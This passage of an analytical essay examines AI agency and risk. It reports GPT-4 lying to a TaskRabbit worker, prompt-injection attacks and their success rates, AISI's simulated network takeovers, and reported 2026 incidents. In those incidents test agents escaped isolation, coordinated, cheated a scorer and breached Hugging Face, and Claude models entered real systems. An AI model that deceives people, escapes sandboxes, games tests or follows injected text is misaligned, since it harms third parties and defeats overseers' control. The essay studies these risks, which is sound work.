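In one famous episode, the model hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for small jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and told the worker it had a vision impairment.

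ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* showed how much the researchers had contributed to what many people had taken as an AI system getting around an obstacle by itself.

| Part of the episode | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The aim of getting an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service, and the idea of hiring a person to create it | The researchers, in the prompt |
| Login details, a false name and a debit card with $250 | The researchers |
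| The description of the job and an offer of $20 | The model |
| Clicking, typing and taking screenshots | A researcher, following the model's commands |
| Asking the worker for more help when the model got stuck | A researcher, who replaced a step of the model's reasoning |
| The false claim about a vision impairment | The model |
| Solving the puzzles | The worker |

The worker created the account, but the model never managed to log in. A second puzzle had expired by the time the model submitted the worker's answer, probably because a person was operating the browser slowly. The model had already given the worker a five-star rating and a 10% tip. OpenAI's shorter description ends when the worker provides the answer, so a reader could easily think the attempt succeeded.

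The episode is weak evidence that the model can act independently, but it is better evidence that the model can deceive. No researcher told the model to lie to the worker or wrote the lie for it. The model could already produce a convincing excuse, and the connection to TaskRabbit let it use one on a real person.

The failures in ARC's test are also hard to interpret. A test with crude tools can show that a system can do a task, but failure is poor evidence that it can't, since a better browser might have been fast enough. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe a more careful version of the test. They looked for the ability to acquire resources, make copies and adapt to new challenges, which they called autonomous replication and adaptation. This time, researchers stepped in only when a model refused a task, not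 when it got stuck.

### Instructions from strangers

In the GPT-4 tests, the people who set up the system also chose its aim. Prompt injection lets someone else choose it. Ordinary software keeps instructions separate from data, so a spreadsheet doesn't delete anything when a cell contains the words "delete everything". A language model receives both as one stream of text, so it may follow text in a document that looks like an instruction.

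Researchers at first worried mostly about users who tried to misdirect the chatbot they were talking to. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker outside the conversation can also misdirect a model by putting text where the model is likely to read it. They demonstrated this on Bing's chatbot and on test applications built on GPT-4. They compared letting a model process unknown text to running an unknown program on a computer.

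Greshake and colleagues also observed that an attacker might only have to define the goal. The model could then work out the steps itself, such as what to search for or how to persuade the user. Such an attack has all four components on Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's list. The attacker supplies the goal, the user's data supplies much of the knowledge of the situation, the model plans and the plugin acts. The model needs no goal of its own because it readily follows instructions, which is also what makes it useful.

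This complicates the view that a text predictor does no serious harm unless its user misuses it. The harm counts as misuse because there is a wrongdoer, but it looks like an accident to the user, who may only have asked for a summary of the morning's email.

An attack of this kind can work even on a model that only reads web pages. The model can give its user a slanted summary, and Greshake and colleagues note that people may trust it because it sounds authoritative and cites sources. A chatbot with no tools can also be attacked if someone pastes in text from an untrustworthy page. Models with tools read such text routinely, and tools that let a model take actions increase the harm an attack can do.

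Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple test for one of the worst outcomes, the theft of private data. It becomes possible when a system combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

A mail plugin may meet all three conditions, since an inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the plugin can reply. Three separate plugins can also meet one condition each, which is another reason to assess plugins in combination. If any condition is missing, this kind of theft should fail, however easily the model is misled.

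Willison's rule is useful because it doesn't require anyone to predict what the model will do. But it covers only data theft. A system that reads text from strangers and can delete files or send money is at risk even if it holds no secrets. One reader also complained that "lethal" is an odd word for a data leak, and most such leaks would be too small to count as severe harm by OpenAI's standard.

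### How often prompt injection works

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives July 2026 results on a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

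| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic published the results that rank its own models highest, so an independent replication would be welcome. Even so, with the same plugins, an attacker's chance of success would vary widely between models, so robustness depends partly on the model.

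The danger also depends on the route an attack takes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what reaches the model and how. This comparison comes close to measuring the danger a plugin adds.

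In a separate test, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. Even with a true failure rate of about 2.3%, a test of 129 similar scenarios would show no failures one time in 20. Real attackers also invent new scenarios, and they can study the defences first.

Repeated attempts help attackers, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder reported that in an earlier Gray Swan test, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. At that rate, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.953^10, or 38%, and 100 would almost always succeed at least once. The measured figures were 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. Attacks evidently never succeed in some situations and succeed quickly in others, so an attacker does better to try many targets than to keep trying one.

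Software around the model can also block attacks. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker that adapted its methods and had 100 attempts in each setting. With Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% against the model with improved safeguards. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that many defences belong outside the model. But Anthropic wrote that a 1% success rate is still a "meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune. At that rate, a widely used agent that encountered 10,000 malicious pages would be successfully attacked about 100 times.

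Companies test for prompt injection unevenly. A comparison in VentureBeat, covering models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found that Anthropic reported injection results for four kinds of use and OpenAI for one, while Google published none. Schneier thinks prompt injection can't be prevented in general, though he sees much better blocking in specific cases. If he is right, operators should assume that some attack will eventually succeed, and should limit what a misled system can do.

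### Tools that read, act and pay

How much harm a misled or mistaken system can do depends on how far its tools reach, how fast they work, whether someone can undo the results, and whether a person has to approve their use first.

| | Reading tools | Acting tools | Paying tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Searching notes or web pages | Sending an email or changing a file | Ordering goods or sending cryptocurrency |
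| Reach | Everything the account can open | Other people and their systems | Anyone who can receive money, up to the spending limit |
| Speed | Seconds, though a person often reads the answer before anything happens | Seconds, with many actions possible before anyone looks | Seconds to submit, sometimes longer to complete |
| Reversibility | The user can correct a wrong answer but can't take back a leaked secret | A backup can restore a file, but a sent email stays sent | A bank may reverse a card payment, but cryptocurrency is usually gone |
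| Value of human approval | Low for each search, high when granting access | High for rare or drastic actions | High for most payments |

What a tool is permitted to do often matters more than whether it reads data, changes it or makes payments. A tool that searches medical records can do more lasting damage than one that adds milk to a shopping list, because a stranger who reads the records can't be made to forget them. A payment tool with a £20 limit may be safer than either.

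Some tools combine many capabilities. Anthropic points out that a browser agent can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and that an attacker who influences the agent can exploit any of these. What the agent can access depends on which accounts the user has logged into. This makes a browser agent harder to assess than a plugin with one preset operation, even though most of its use may be harmless.

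Approval is the easiest safeguard to add, but it is also one of the easiest to weaken with too many requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments of £50 each month and gets five wrong. Its owner, who must approve each payment, catches four of the errors, so the loss is £50. If the agent makes 10,000 payments with the same error rate, 50 are wrong. With ten times as many requests to review, the owner catches only 20 of them, and the loss is £1,500, or 30 times as much for ten times the activity. This invented example shows why requiring approval for every action can be worse than requiring it only for large or irreversible ones.

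### Whether plugins create danger

The chance that a model's output leads to a particular harm through a plugin is roughly a product:

chance of harm = chance the model writes a harmful request × chance the request takes effect × chance that nobody stops or reverses it

Without a plugin, the middle factor is the chance that a person carries out what the model wrote. With a plugin, software carries it out, so this factor may be close to 1. The plugin therefore creates a danger if the factor was zero before, and increases an existing danger if it was small. Suppose that a model writes a harmful request once in 1,000 replies, that a reader would act on it 5% of the time, and that nobody would step in afterwards. The chance of harm is then 1 in 20,000 per reply. If software always acts on the request and someone stops or reverses 30% of the results, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,400, which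 is 14 times as high.

Plugins create danger most clearly in accidents and prompt injection. Few users who read "delete these 400 emails" in a chat window would do it by hand without thinking, but software may do it at once. Prompt injection also gives an attacker who has never met the user a way to use that user's accounts. The doubters are right that this kind of danger begins, or very nearly begins, when somebody connects the model to a tool.

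For deliberate misuse, plugins mostly increase a danger that already existed. A fraudster could copy a model's text into an email without them. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 wrote realistic phishing messages when given background on the target, but it struggled with recent facts and with finding targets. Plugins that provide current information would plausibly reduce those weaknesses, but how much they help a fraudster depends on what the fraudster could already do with an ordinary search engine.

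Tests with tools can also help show how much the model itself contributes, which is the first factor. GPT-4 could write a plausible excuse before anyone connected it to TaskRabbit, and it could follow a chain of chemical searches before it had search tools. Testers discovered these abilities by attaching the tools. A company that tests a model only in a chat window may therefore call it safe and then be surprised by the abilities its customers' plugins reveal.

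A plugin can change the first factor in the product without changing the model's weights, because it brings new text into the input, some of it from strangers, and the model responds to that text. This is why GPT-5.6 could be robust in a chat and less robust with tools. An assessor therefore can't measure the model and the plugin separately and multiply the results.

The plugins of 2023 probably changed the risk of loss of control very little, because the models using them were too weak. GPT-4 had failed to replicate itself even with money, a computer and help from researchers. But a plugin can keep the permissions a user gave it when the company replaces the model with a stronger one, and access that was tolerable for GPT-4 may be reckless for its successor. One writer warned in March 2023 that businesses would soon depend on such connections so heavily that they could not accept an outage.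 If so, companies should restrict permissions when they are first requested and review them every time they replace the model.

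## Planning, tools and goals combined

The doubters' case is strongest on loss of control. Their modest claim, that a text predictor will not cause it, assumes that escaping control takes several abilities at once. Some of the people most worried about AI agree, and two papers list the abilities they have in mind. The lists differ, mostly over tools, but according to both, a system that lacks one item is much less of a threat. In 2026, AI companies and a British government institute tested systems that had nearly everything on the lists, and some of those systems broke into the computers of real companies.

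### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers how AI systems might permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He restricts his argument to systems that meet three conditions:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
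- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people, and it uses that knowledge when it plans.

His standard example of agentic planning is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A system has to be similar enough to a person that we can predict its behaviour in the same way, but it doesn't have to think as a person does. The chess program AlphaZero meets this standard, unlike a thermostat. A system with strategic awareness should be able to work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only a Go board.

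The conditions don't require a long-term or permanent objective, so a system that plans only after someone gives it a task can qualify. They don't require tools either. Carlsmith allows that a system which can only answer questions may still count as an agent. An answer is also an action. Suppose a company asks a system whether to replace it with a newer one. If the system chooses its answer by predicting which reply will keep it running, it is planning, even though the company would be the one to act on the answer.

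However, a model can write a plan without being an agentic planner. A model that completes "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan" has produced a plan, but it hasn't chosen its words to promote an objective of its own. Two chatbots could therefore give the same answer when only one of them is an agentic planner, and a reader couldn't tell which from the answer alone. This supports the doubters, because solving block-stacking problems in writing isn't enough to meet the agentic planning condition. But a system can meet that condition without any tools, which weakens their case.

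Carlsmith chose conditions that are closer to necessary than sufficient, and he expects some systems that meet all three to pose no great threat. He therefore avoids the doubters' mistake of saying "until", which implies that a system becomes dangerous once it meets the conditions.

### The three pillars of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency differently, into the three "pillars" of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. A system can have more or less of each.

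Affordances are the ways a system can affect the world. The paper's example of someone with none is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but unable to move. The example also shows that even a very limited way to communicate is an affordance, because many people with the syndrome can blink or move their eyes, and some have used this to hold conversations.

Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when the evidence doesn't require it. A program trained only to estimate accurately whether a photo shows a cat or a dog has no such preference. It would gain one if its developers made it give cats twice the weight. By this definition a base model has no goals, but training it on instructions and rewards usually gives it some.

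Intelligence covers knowledge, memory and reasoning. Bengio and colleagues treat planning as a special kind of reasoning, used to find the sequence of actions most likely to succeed.

| Component | Cotton-Barratt and Douglas | Carlsmith | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aim | Goals | Part of agentic planning | Goal-directedness |
| Planning | Planning capacity | Agentic planning | Part of intelligence |
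| Knowledge of the situation | Situational awareness | Strategic awareness | Part of intelligence |
| Means of acting | Implementation capacity | No separate condition | Affordances |
| Exceptional skill | Not required | Advanced capability | A high degree of intelligence |

The disagreement over tools is smaller than it looks in the table. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system on an isolated computer still has some affordances, because it can influence the people who operate it. An internet connection adds many more. They point out that the head of an organization could now do the whole job remotely, so limiting a system to the internet restricts it very little.

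They argue that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Grey and Segerie similarly write that agency becomes dangerous when combined with other abilities, such as deception, and is not risky in itself.

### Removing one condition at a time

People can still misuse a system that has no goals, and Bengio and colleagues mention weapons design and propaganda as examples. Accidents also remain possible, since a chatbot without goals can still give bad advice. For loss of control, Carlsmith compares a system without goals to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid the clean-up. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people step in.

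That seems right, with two qualifications. Confining a system to the power it already has does little to limit the harm if somebody has put it in charge of an electricity grid. Harm can also be hard to stop even when its cause has no goals. Carlsmith mentions computer viruses and pathogens, which spread although they lack the kind of agency and intelligence he is discussing. If loss of control only means that operators can't stop or reverse the harm, a computer virus can cause it. The full combination is necessary for something worse, a system that studies each new defence and finds a way round it.

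A system that has goals and tools but plans poorly will mostly fail, as GPT-4 did when researchers tested whether it could copy itself. It can still cause accidents, perhaps more of them, by deleting the wrong files or paying the wrong person. Other systems can plan but have only a narrow understanding of the world. A self-driving car plans routes and can kill someone, but it doesn't represent the fact that controlling its owners would help it arrive. Bengio and colleagues think people may be able to operate such narrow systems safely, though they warn that several of them might collude.

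A model without tools can still cause harm through the people who read its output, such as by persuading them or giving them bad advice. Removing tools also protects people only as long as the tools stay removed. A system with enough of one condition may be able to acquire another, even though the conditions are listed separately. For example, a very capable system might find its own way onto the internet. Goals are even easier to restore, because a user can type one in.

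### AISI's simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has deliberately tested the combination, with people supplying whatever the model lacked. Its simulation "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first scouting to complete takeover, that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

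In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still be at least three successes ahead about 18% of the time by chance. Its results on the second simulation make a real improvement more likely. The improvement at each step could be small. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need 96.3% reliability at each step to have a 30% chance of finishing, and 98.4% to have a 60% chance.

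AISI writes that these simulations require sustained planning and execution, so the results are good evidence that a model with tools can carry out a long plan. They are much weaker evidence about attacks on a real company, because the simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The attack also started from inside the network.

The test is relevant to misuse and to how well a system that got out of control could stay out of control. It provides no evidence about what the model would do unasked, because AISI told it to attack and gave it access.

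### The breach of Hugging Face

Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on 898 hacking problems, in which each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI intended to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to find out what the models could do. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

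The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including written reasoning.

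Many of the problems could not be solved by the permitted route. Stuck agents found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared server, and agents also reached the internet from it. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into a Modal Labs customer's environment and a user's account on a third service.

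The agents were trying to pass their test. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden text, but after reading a paper about the test, they concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents planned a great deal. They specialized in different parts of the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from that agent, directly or through others. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran. This fits Carlsmith's view that many smaller systems can meet his conditions together. The coordination was far from perfect,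 and agents sometimes spoiled one another's work.

The agents' aims also changed. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own problems and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts such behaviour. Other agents gave up their own chance of passing to run an experiment for the rest, which is hard to explain as simple self-preservation. One wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused, but continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

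Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, and some wrote that they would wait for their access to return. Agents also turned back to OpenAI's network and continued there until OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier if it had known what they were doing. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasizes that the company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. Axios reports that a monitoring tool flagged the agents' messages as early as 27 June, but that the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop.

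Some details may be unreliable. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. That model was one of those that had taken part in the attack, and it made mistakes they didn't catch for some time. The main numbers and the order of events are probably sound. The agents' motives are less certain, although both investigations trace them to the test.

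### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, each involving a different organization, in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to the organization's real systems. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs.

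That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, but the figure doesn't measure how likely the models are to break into a real system when they can reach one. Most of those runs presumably gave them no access to one.

Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was looking for hidden information in a hacking exercise and mistook the real systems it came across for part of the exercise. The earliest break-in was in April, but Anthropic didn't notice until about three months later, after it began the review on 23 July.

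If the models did misunderstand where they were, they were following their instructions in the wrong place, and these incidents are closer to accidents than the attack on Hugging Face was. In that attack, many of OpenAI's agents wrote that they were going beyond their task and carried on.

| | AISI's simulated attack | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | The testers | A test problem, and later other agents | Test problems |
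| Planning shown | Up to 32 steps in sequence | Several days of work divided among hundreds of agents | At least enough to get into a real system |
| Connection that made it possible | Network access that the testers granted | A shared server that led to the internet | Internet access that somebody left open by mistake |
| Whether the goal outlasted the task | No sign that it did | It passed from one agent to another, but only while tests were running | Apparently not |

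### How well the lists fit

All three of Bengio's pillars were present in the Hugging Face breach, as one would expect from the paper. But OpenAI had tried to limit one of them, affordances, by cutting the agents off from the internet and from each other. The agents used their skill at hacking to restore both connections. Removing a pillar is therefore a good safeguard only while the other two are too weak to restore it. This is a serious problem for the advice to remove one, at least when that pillar is affordances and the system is good with computers.

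Carlsmith's conditions fit this case less well. The agents clearly planned in pursuit of an objective. They may have had advanced capability in hacking, though nobody compared them with the best human hackers. Their strategic awareness was uneven: they understood the value of passwords and access, but they misjudged the scorer they were trying to fool, and the investigations don't describe them as seeking power over people. They still carried out a real breach, so evidently that doesn't require much strategic awareness.

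This shows that Carlsmith's conditions are a poor test of whether a system might harm somebody without permission. It doesn't refute his argument, because they are conditions for the permanent loss of human power. He argues that AI systems would first seek power in ways that together do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and the breach did far less.

Whether OpenAI lost control depends on how strictly one defines the phrase. For four or five days its agents acted against its wishes on other companies' computers, and private data that strangers have seen can't be made private again. But the company could switch the agents off and did so. It failed to notice what they were doing, a problem that better monitoring can fix. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

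### Assigned tasks and careless tests

A sceptic can attribute the whole record to bad testing. Companies told models to hack, switched off the usual safeguards and left a way out of the test environment. OpenAI also gave its agents problems that nobody could solve by permitted means. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another. Anthropic blamed a "configuration error" for giving its models internet access, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). On this reading, the systems had no goals of their own, and people should test them more carefully.

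Much of this is true. *An AI Security Facepalm*, from the consultancy Forrester, also attributes the Hugging Face breach to a narrow goal that OpenAI had set. OpenAI's later experiments support the sceptic too. When the company ran models with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold. That software and those instructions evidently matter a great deal, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

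But the sceptic has conceded the main point about goals, because a system that can break into a company while pursuing a goal somebody typed in doesn't need one of its own to do unauthorized harm. Companies routinely assign goals to agents, and some of those goals will turn out to be impossible. A careless test explains why the agents had an opportunity but not why they took it, since they had been told to use only the intended flaw and that any other approach would fail.

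The hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when many agents are running. If each of the 700 attackers had been 100 times less likely to take part, about seven would have done so. Seven might have achieved very little, because most agents joined only after others had made progress. But a single agent started the main message board.

Training may also have given the model a lasting tendency to cheat. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board a few days before the breach, and agents in the new tests soon built another. When the company reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that complex cheating and unauthorized messages between agents had both become more common as the run went on. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. OpenAI says only that this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger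 claim. If that is right, the goal of passing a particular test came from the prompt and ended with the test, but a readiness to pass tests by forbidden means was in the weights and would have carried over to the next task.

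## Systems built only to predict

If a system needs goals before it will work around the people trying to stop it, one remedy is to build powerful systems without goals. Such a system would only estimate probabilities. A doctor could ask it whether a drug is likely to work, and a company could ask whether an agent's next action is likely to hurt anybody. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described three pillars of agency and proposed removing one of them, goal-directedness. They call their design Scientist AI, after an idealized scientist who explains the world without trying to change it.

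A system built only to predict would fit the doubters' description of a text predictor. Current chatbots don't, because developers trained them on rewards, and even a base model imitates people who have goals. But a system that only predicts could still affect the world through its forecasts, and its owners might later turn it into one that does more than predict.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

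A prediction can affect the outcome it predicts. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can help cause the failure, because depositors who believe it withdraw their money. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020.

Ordinary training assumes that outcomes come from the same source whatever the model predicts. In performative prediction, the source depends on which model people are using. Write θ for the model's weights, ℓ for the penalty on a prediction, and D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes once people act on that model's forecasts. The expected penalty in use is

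R(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where the outcome z comes from D(θ)

The weights appear twice, so changing them can lower the penalty either by adjusting the forecasts to fit what happens or by making events fit the forecasts.

Suppose that depositors trust a model that publishes the chance of a run on their bank. While the published figure is below 60%, they stay fairly calm, and the true chance is 30%. At 60% or above, many of them rush to withdraw their money, and the true chance is 95%. (All these figures are invented.) If the model publishes p and the true chance is r, the expected value of the usual training penalty is

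−r × log p − (1 − r) × log(1 − p)

| Published forecast | True chance of a run after publication | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.76 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.61 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.20 |

The forecasts of 30% and 95% both confirm themselves. Across many such banks, runs would happen as often as the model predicted, so an auditor who checked only that would pass either forecast. But the penalty is lower when the outcome is more certain, and the outcome is more certain in a panic than in an ordinary year. If a company tries several versions of the model in public and keeps the most accurate, it will keep the one that causes runs. Even the forecast of 60%, which is badly wrong, gets a lower penalty than the correct forecast of 30%, because it sets off the panic.

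The company's selection rule is enough to favour the version of the model that causes a bank run, even though nobody in this example wants one. The model doesn't need a goal for this to happen.

Retraining on each year's results is less harmful than this contest between versions. If a model starts by forecasting 10%, runs occur at 30% of banks, and retraining moves the forecast to 30%, where it stays. The forecast reaches 95% only if it starts at 60% or above. Retraining settles on whichever self-confirming forecast it reaches, while choosing by accuracy in use favours the more predictable one.

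### Why training on old records is different

A language model in its first stage of training learns from text that already exists. Its predictions can't change that text, so D no longer depends on θ. Suppose that old records show runs at 30% of comparable banks. The expected penalty on those records is 0.61 for a forecast of 30%, as before, and 2.11 for a forecast of 95%. Training on past records therefore strongly favours the 30% forecast, which does no damage.

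*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023), a long study of how people could safely use a model that only predicts, makes the same point about language models. It adds that training on old records doesn't reward a model for taking its own influence into account, but doesn't teach it to ignore that influence either, because the records contain no case in which the model's forecast should have affected the outcome and didn't. A capable model forecasting next year's share prices might account for investors reading its answer, and look for an answer that would still be right after they had acted on it. If it predicted a fall in prices, the prediction could then cause the fall.

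They worry about this because predictable worlds are often bad. Dead people, for example, are easier to predict than living ones. Readers would refuse to act on many of the worst forecasts, but they might still act on forecasts that only look good, because people are poor judges of complicated futures. People would also sometimes act on a forecast they dislike. An investor who hears that prices will fall does better to sell, even though everyone would be better off if nobody sold.

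A model's predictions can also change the records used to train the next model. If an earlier model's published forecast of 95% caused a wave of runs, a new model trained on accurate records of them will learn that runs are common. The damage from the earlier model passes to its successor, even though no training signal favours causing runs. Much of the web now contains text written by language models or by people responding to them.

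One remedy is for people to commit to discarding some randomly chosen forecasts unread, and to ask the model what will happen if its forecast is discarded. In the bank example, that gives 30%. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper similarly suggests asking for forecasts about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no effect. Hubinger and colleagues are not very hopeful about such methods, because other models may be predicting what this one would have said, and people may be acting on those predictions. The remedy still seems adequate for a forecast about one bank, but weaker if many institutions rely on similar models.

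### Predicting what a dangerous AI would write

To predict text, a model has to predict the text's authors, some of whom may be AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the more serious problem. They think of a language model as predicting what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process by which text reaches the training data. The prompt is what the camera has already recorded, and the model infers what probably produced it.

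A very strong game of chess illustrates the problem. In 1990, the player was probably a brilliant human, but by 2022 it was probably a computer. Similarly, if somebody asks a predictor for work far better than people usually produce, it may predict that an AI wrote the work and continue the text as that AI would.

Suppose that a researcher asks for a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe, dated one year from now. The model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 that people will write one by then. It also gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that a hidden, hostile AI exists and would publish a false solution to mislead its readers. Given that the document exists, the chance that the hostile AI wrote it is about

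0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) = 91%

If the researcher had asked for something that people had a 10% chance of writing, the same calculation would give 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why ambitious requests are riskier than modest ones. Clever wording can't remove the risk, because a sufficiently capable AI could have faked whatever the prompt describes.

This can happen even if no such AI exists, because the model only has to treat one as possible. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent either, since a person doing their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write would also give bad advice.

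The evidence that models do this is thin. Hubinger and colleagues had an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family write an article on the future of AI, and the article ended by stating that an AI had written it. They point out that OpenAI had trained this model further, which may explain the remark. They also mostly assume that reading a predicted hostile text would be fatal, which seems too strong for a model of ordinary ability, because it would probably imitate a brilliant manipulator poorly. The concern grows as models get better at prediction and as people ask them for things that no person has done.

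One partial remedy is to remove AI-written text from the training data, though a hostile AI might still persuade a person to write what it wanted. Another is to ask the model about an imagined world where AI research had stalled. The simplest advice in the study is to request only work that capable people could plausibly have done. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless regard careful use of predictive models as the safest known way to get work from AI at or slightly above human level.

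### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

One problem with a text predictor is that it estimates what somebody would write in a document called "A full solution", when the reader wants to know whether the solution works. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Scientist AI that would estimate the truth of a claim directly. The paper calls this system disinterested because the consequences of its predictions play no part in its training.

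In this design, software would first label the training text by turning each source into a statement that is certainly true, such as "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward." The statement establishes only that someone made the claim. The software can enter measurements, program outputs and proven results as facts. To explain why someone made a claim, the predictor must also estimate whether it is true, because a claim's truth often helps explain why people make it. A user can then ask whether the Earth is accelerating upward and get a different answer from the one the society would give.

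Labelling also changes what the predictor learns from text about goals. A base model trained on "please don't switch me off" learns to continue in the same voice, whereas the disinterested predictor would treat the sentence as evidence about whoever said it. It would likewise treat an instruction planted in a web page as a record of what somebody wrote. This gives some reason to expect it to resist prompt injection, though the paper's guarantee doesn't cover that.

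The target of training is what statisticians call a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that follow from fixed starting beliefs and a fixed body of data. If P₀ is the starting belief and D the data, the right answer to the question "how likely is y, given x?" is

P₀(y | x, D)

This number doesn't depend on what anyone wants to happen, but it may still be wrong if the data are poor. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean only that the answer reports these probabilities and serves no further purpose.

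Training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that the penalty, the weight updates and the choice between saved versions must not depend on what happens after people use the predictions. This rules out the contest between bank forecasts, and even selecting a predictor because its forecasts prevent bank runs, since that would also train it to steer events. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, as long as training doesn't reward it for those effects.

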